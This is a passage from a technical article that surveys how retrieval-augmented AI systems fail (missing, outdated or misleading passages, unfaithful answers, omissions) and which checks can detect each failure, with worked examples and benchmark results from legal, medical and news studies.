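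If every passage is accurate, nearly all unfaithful answers will also be false, and the experiment will mostly test the effect of adding text to the prompt. Some passages should therefore contain a false answer, as in *FaithEval*. The researchers could then label each answer given with a passage twice, once for faithfulness and once for truth, and train a probe on each set of labels. If only the truth probe worked on closed-book answers, the faithfulness probe would have failed because it had learned to detect unfaithfulness rather than falsehood. If both failed, the change in the prompt would be the more likely cause.

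Researchers may struggle to collect enough comparable errors in the two settings. Farquhar and colleagues removed the passages from their datasets because models given the passages made too few mistakes. Harder passages would produce more mistakes, but many of these would be misreadings, while many closed-book errors come from missing knowledge. A probe trained in one setting might then fail in the other because its training data lacked that kind of error. Researchers could compare similar errors in the two settings by recording whether the model can answer each question from memory.

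## What retrieval-augmented systems need to check

A retrieval-augmented system can go wrong before the model generates any text. Suppose someone asks one whether The Mill takes reservations. The Mill now does, but only from Monday to Thursday. The system can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What the search returns | Answer | Check that can detect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The passages lack the answer | A review of the pasta and the terrace | "Yes, it takes reservations." | A sufficiency check before the model answers, or a support check afterwards |
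| The passages are out of date | The old record, with reservations = no | "No, it doesn't." | A comparison with newer or independent evidence |
| The answer departs from the passages | The current website, with the reservation days | "No, it only takes walk-ins." | A support check |
| The answer leaves out a qualification | The current website | "Yes, it takes reservations." | A coverage check |

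A *sufficiency check* tests whether the passages contain an answer to the question. The old record passes because it contains one, and a support check then accepts the answer "No, it doesn't." Both checks also accept the incomplete answer from the website, although it will mislead anyone who wants a table on Saturday. A *coverage check* needs a list of facts that the answer should state. With that list, the half of Dušek and Kasner's entailment check that detects omissions would find the missing days.

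### A perfect support check on 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, a system's answers contain 1,000 claims, and the retrieved passages support 900 of them. Of these 900, 45 are false because the source is wrong. Of the 100 unsupported claims, 60 are false. A support check that flags every unsupported claim would therefore catch 60 of the 105 false claims.

| | True | False | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
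| Supported | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Unsupported | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

A perfect support check flags exactly the 100 unsupported claims. These include 60 of the 105 false claims (57%), and the other 40 claims it flags are true. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfaithful claims and (1 + 60/105 − 40/895) / 2, or about 0.76, for detecting false ones.

Deleting every flagged claim would cut the share of false claims from 10.5% to 5%. The other 45 false claims match their source, so a better source could lower the share further but a better support check could not. If an updated database corrected 36 of those 45 errors, only 69 claims would be false before deletion, and the same check would catch 60 of them, or 87%.

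The table counts only claims that the answers made. If the answers also left out 50 important qualifications, none of its numbers would change.

Real verifiers make mistakes as well, and false alarms take up a larger share of their flags when errors are rare.

### Passages that lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it answers. For the same reason, a context with a wrong answer can be sufficient.

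Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, correctly judged whether the context was sufficient to answer the question in 93% of 115 hand-labelled cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from standard datasets and found that leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these answers came from memory, and some were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions. A system that declined to answer whenever the context was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers.

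Adding passages also made models less willing to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without passages and 52% with them.

Telling a model to decline when the documents lack the answer does not reliably stop it from answering, at least for smaller models. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in that case. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient passages, and some also declined up to 30% of the questions they could have answered. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading models.

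Insufficient passages can look very relevant. One of their examples asks when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the one with the year, the passages are still about the right people and the right film, but they no longer contain the answer.

Chen and colleagues built a scorer, RINSE, that reads the question and passages before the model answers. It adds up three signals:

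- whether the passages cover every part of the question;
- whether any passage contains text that could be an answer;
- whether the internal state of a small language model, after it reads the passages together, resembles its state for sufficient evidence.

RINSE scored the sufficient version of a case higher than the insufficient version 83.7% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, scored 78.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-6 Luna because it gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so many pairs tied and counted as half. On one dataset, choosing by the number of passages alone identified the sufficient version 89% of the time. When Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE's score on that dataset fell from 92.6% to 77.3%, about the same as GPT-6 Luna's.

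As a gate in front of the 12 models, RINSE reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 64% to 51%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86% to 78%. With 300 cases of each kind, that prevents about 38 unsupported answers and loses about 23 legitimate ones.

A single verdict also doesn't suit a question that the passages only partly answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions, where a model should answer some parts and decline others.

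A little evidence from medical practice suggests that missing passages matter. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, physicians rated ChatGPT's answers to questions from informed-consent consultations. They found hallucinations in 15 of 39 answers produced without documents and in 5 of 52 produced with them. For four of those five, the documents contained nothing relevant. The numbers are very small, but a sufficiency check could have flagged those four before the system answered.

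### Passages that are wrong or out of date

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates misleading evidence by replacing the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. Telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising, since nothing in the altered passage marks it as false. As in *FaithEval*, a model that repeats the wrong answer is still faithful to the passage.

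Two of the five methods in that study compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the passages. Disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong. For example, if a model learned The Mill's old policy in training, its answer without the passages will conflict with the current website, and the website will be right.

Conflict between passages is easier to notice. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and declined to answer, while many other models relied on one passage and ignored the rest. But Claude models also tended to decline when they had enough evidence, so part of this success may reflect general caution.

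In law, a genuine passage can still be the wrong authority. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real ruling that no court has overturned. But the answer relied on that ruling's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older case that the Supreme Court has overturned. A support verifier that read only the cited ruling could well accept the answer.

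*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check whether a source has authority for the claim, given the jurisdiction, the date and the source's status. A system can only check this if it stores those details with each passage. It could then reject an overturned ruling before it reaches the model, which is probably easier than spotting the error in a fluent answer.

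### Answers that depart from their passages

The best data on this failure come from law. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used GPT-4 to write 317 questions about the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code, and had a legal expert validate them. They tested four models with BM25, which searches by keyword, and E5, which searches by meaning. An automatic verifier compared each claim with the retrieved passages and a reference answer.

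The following percentages are for the GDPR questions with E5, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Supported, in the reference answer | Supported, not in the reference answer | Unsupported, in the reference answer | Unsupported, not in the reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4 | 42.7 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45.6 | 46.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 | 37.2 | 7.9 | 3.0 |
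| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 34.8 | 8.6 | 5.6 |

This resembles the 1,000-claim table, but a claim missing from the reference answer may still be a correct detail. The large numbers in the third column therefore don't mean that the law itself misled the models.

If the reference answers are right, unsupported claims that match them are true. These make up about 72% of GPT-4o's unsupported claims and 61% of GPT-5's, compared with roughly 40% for the two smaller models. This fits the pattern in summarization, where models with more background knowledge added more true information that was not in the source.

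These figures are rough because the verifier misses most contradictions. It found only 1 of the 7 that the expert labelled in the GDPR claims and 8 of the 24 in the civil-code claims. It was much better at recognising support, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.86.

A low error rate per claim can still mean many faulty answers. A follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), reports that GPT-5 with BM25 had hallucinations in 1.5% of its GDPR claims but in 20% of its answers. The average answer had about 18 claims, any of which could be wrong.

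Magesh and colleagues studied commercial legal tools and scored correctness and support separately. They call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. An answer saying that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it counts as a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona* as support. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave hallucinated answers to more than one in six of the 202 questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for a third.

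The researchers judged support only for correct answers, so the study doesn't show how many wrong answers faithfully repeated a source. The tests also date from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the products tested appear to have been earlier versions.

The European Broadcasting Union (2025) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluate more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that 31% had serious sourcing problems, 20% had major accuracy problems and 45% had at least one significant problem. These totals imply that between 11% and 25% of the answers had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem, so a score for accuracy alone would have missed them.

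Answers can become better supported by a source without becoming much more accurate. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, adding a German clinical guideline to the prompt cut hallucinated content from 42% to 4%, according to an automatic judge. Accuracy rose mainly in the weaker models, with little or no clear gain in the strong ones, which may already have been able to answer many of the questions without the guideline.

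### Answers that leave something out

An accurate quotation can mislead if the answer omits what follows it. Magesh and colleagues found that Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land and cited a Missouri Supreme Court ruling without saying that the ruling held the law unconstitutional. A verifier that received only the passage describing the law would probably accept the answer. The researchers counted this as a hallucination, but generally treated partial answers as correct, so their hallucination rates exclude most omissions.

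*Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* counts omissions directly. Experts reviewed 75 chatbot answers about rectal prolapse and found no substantive factual errors. But 6 of the 50 answers they checked for critical omissions had one, and 5 of those 6 came from DeepSeek. The study tested ordinary chatbots and checked only ten answers from each for omissions, so it gives little idea of the rate in RAG systems. It does show that answers can look almost perfectly accurate and still omit something a patient needs.

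Das and colleagues' benchmark measures omissions in RAG systems and separates those caused by the search from those caused by the model. It breaks each reference answer into facts, then checks whether the retrieved passages contain them and whether the model's answer states them. These are the percentages for two models on the GDPR questions, both using BM25 retrieval.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
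| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims in the answer that the passages support | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Reference facts that the passages contain | 82.2 | 82.9 |
| Of those facts, share that the answer states | 83.1 | 69.0 |
| All reference facts that the answer states | 77.7 | 62.1 |

The passages were about equally good for both models, and Llama would score slightly higher on support. But Llama left out 38% of the reference facts, compared with 22% for GPT-4o. A better search would have prevented fewer than half of Llama's omissions, because the model often failed to use facts that the search had found.

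Not every fact in a reference answer is essential, so these rates probably overstate the harm. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) uses a stricter list of "must-have statements", the facts an adequate answer requires. Experts judged whether each retrieved passage supported each statement, as part of a study with 80,482 annotations. Retrieving more passages improved coverage only gradually and brought in more irrelevant text.

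That much expert work is practical for a test set or a list of common questions, but not for every question a live system receives. A check that needs less work could look only for conditions and exceptions. For each claim, a judge would read the cited passage, find any limit on the claim, and check whether the answer mentions it. For The Mill, the judge would find "Monday to Thursday" on the website and flag the answer for leaving it out. The judge would not find a condition that appears only in a passage the search missed.

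### How current tools divide the work

*SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit with two checks. An answerability check runs on the question and context before the model answers, and a faithfulness check runs on the question, context and answer afterwards. Either check can use a probe, a judge or an uncertainty estimator. Each returns a probability and a label, and can also return details such as which words look unsupported.

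A detector can be good at spotting unfaithful answers but poor at telling whether a question is answerable. On SQuAD 2.0, a question set that includes unanswerable ones, a judge based on ModernBERT had an AUROC of 0.74 for unfaithful answers and 0.50 for answerability. The best judge, a trained model with 4 billion parameters, did well on both, at 0.87 and 0.96.

Parchiev and colleagues also added the checks to an AI agent that answers questions from stored memories of past conversations, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. These are the results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published percentages.

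| Checks | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 624 | 376 | 0 |
| Answerability only | 571 | 217 | 212 |
| Faithfulness only | 550 | 250 | 200 |
| Both | 508 | 133 | 359 |

With both checks, the agent's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 62.4% to 79.3%. It gave 243 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions, but also 116 fewer right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The researchers set the cut-offs using the scores on the test questions themselves, so a live system might do somewhat worse.

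With a different memory system, Mem0, the answerability check raised accuracy from 37.8% to 43.5%, but the share of unfaithful answers also rose, from 35.1% to 40.9%, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

Neither of SIRIN's checks tests whether the source is correct or whether the answer is complete. Other open-source toolkits have similar gaps. RAGAS, for example, scores faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the context supports. If every verdict were correct, the 1,000 claims above would score 90%, and the score would not reflect the 45 errors in the source or anything the answers left out.

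Commercial promises can be narrower still. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Such a promise covers invented cases but none of the four failures in the reservation example.

### One score or separate flags

The main argument for a single score is that a system has to make one decision about each answer, such as whether to show it. Combining weak signals can also make that decision more accurate. Joren and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the sufficiency verdict and the model's confidence in its own answer, and had the system decline to answer when the predicted risk was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this improved accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at some settings on one dataset, but made no difference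 on another.

Separate flags also produce more false alarms if each one can block an answer. Suppose four checks each wrongly flag 5% of good answers, independently of one another. Then 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 19%, of good answers get at least one flag. A system that combines the checks into one score can require stronger evidence before blocking an answer.

Separate flags are useful because the failures need different remedies. Missing evidence requires another search, an outdated record needs to be corrected, an unfaithful answer needs to be rewritten, and an omission needs an extra sentence. Suppose a system averages a score for support and a score for truth. The answer "No, it doesn't", based on The Mill's old record, is supported but false. The answer "Yes, it takes reservations", based on the pasta review, is unsupported but true. Both get 0.5, although the first needs a new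 record and the second needs a better citation.

People who review answers also need to know which kind of error to look for. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that shows reviewers both the omissions and the unsupported claims in a summary. Reviewers check an omission by looking in the summary for something the transcript says, and an unsupported claim by searching the transcript for evidence, so a single score covering both would be of little help.

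It seems best to keep each check's result separate and calculate the final decision from them. This preserves most of the benefit of a combined score, and the operator can change the weights without rerunning the checks. A legal service might block any unsupported claim, while a general assistant might only label it. The extra checks take time and money, so a low-risk service may reasonably run only one or two.

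### When a claim is true but unsupported

When a support check flags a claim, the operator usually doesn't know whether the claim is true. A sensible next step is to search for evidence about that claim alone. Suppose that, for the 100 unsupported claims in the example, this second search finds good evidence for 30 of the 40 true ones and misleading evidence for 3 of the 60 false ones. The system keeps these 33 with their new citations and deletes the other 67. It loses 10 true claims, compared with 40 if it had deleted all 100, but it also keeps 3 false ones.

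The new citation has to support the claim. Attaching the most similar passage would give a true but unsourced statement a misleading source. Magesh and colleagues treat a correct answer without a citation as incomplete, but a correct answer with an unsuitable citation as a hallucination.

If the search finds no source for a claim, what the system should do depends on the task. A summary of a deposition or a medical record should contain only what is in the document, so the system should delete the claim even if it is common knowledge. A general assistant can keep the claim and say where it came from. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, models sometimes pointed out that the guideline excerpts were insufficient and then answered from general medical knowledge. That disclosure at least lets readers treat the answer with more caution.

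Inferences need their own rule because a useful answer often goes a little beyond its source. *CogniBench* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes three standards, from loosest to strictest. An inference is *rational* if it is reasonable to believe, *grounded* if it follows from the context, and *unequivocal* if no other reading is reasonable. The paper suggests the rational standard for fictional characters, the grounded standard for ordinary assistants, and the unequivocal standard for uses such as medicine and law. An operator could use the same scale to decide which unsupported statements to delete.

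Sometimes a claim contradicts the source instead of just adding to it. If a model answers "The Mill takes reservations", contradicting the restaurant's record, deleting the sentence would make the answer faithful, but the record would stay wrong and mislead the next person who asks. Someone should check the record with the restaurant.
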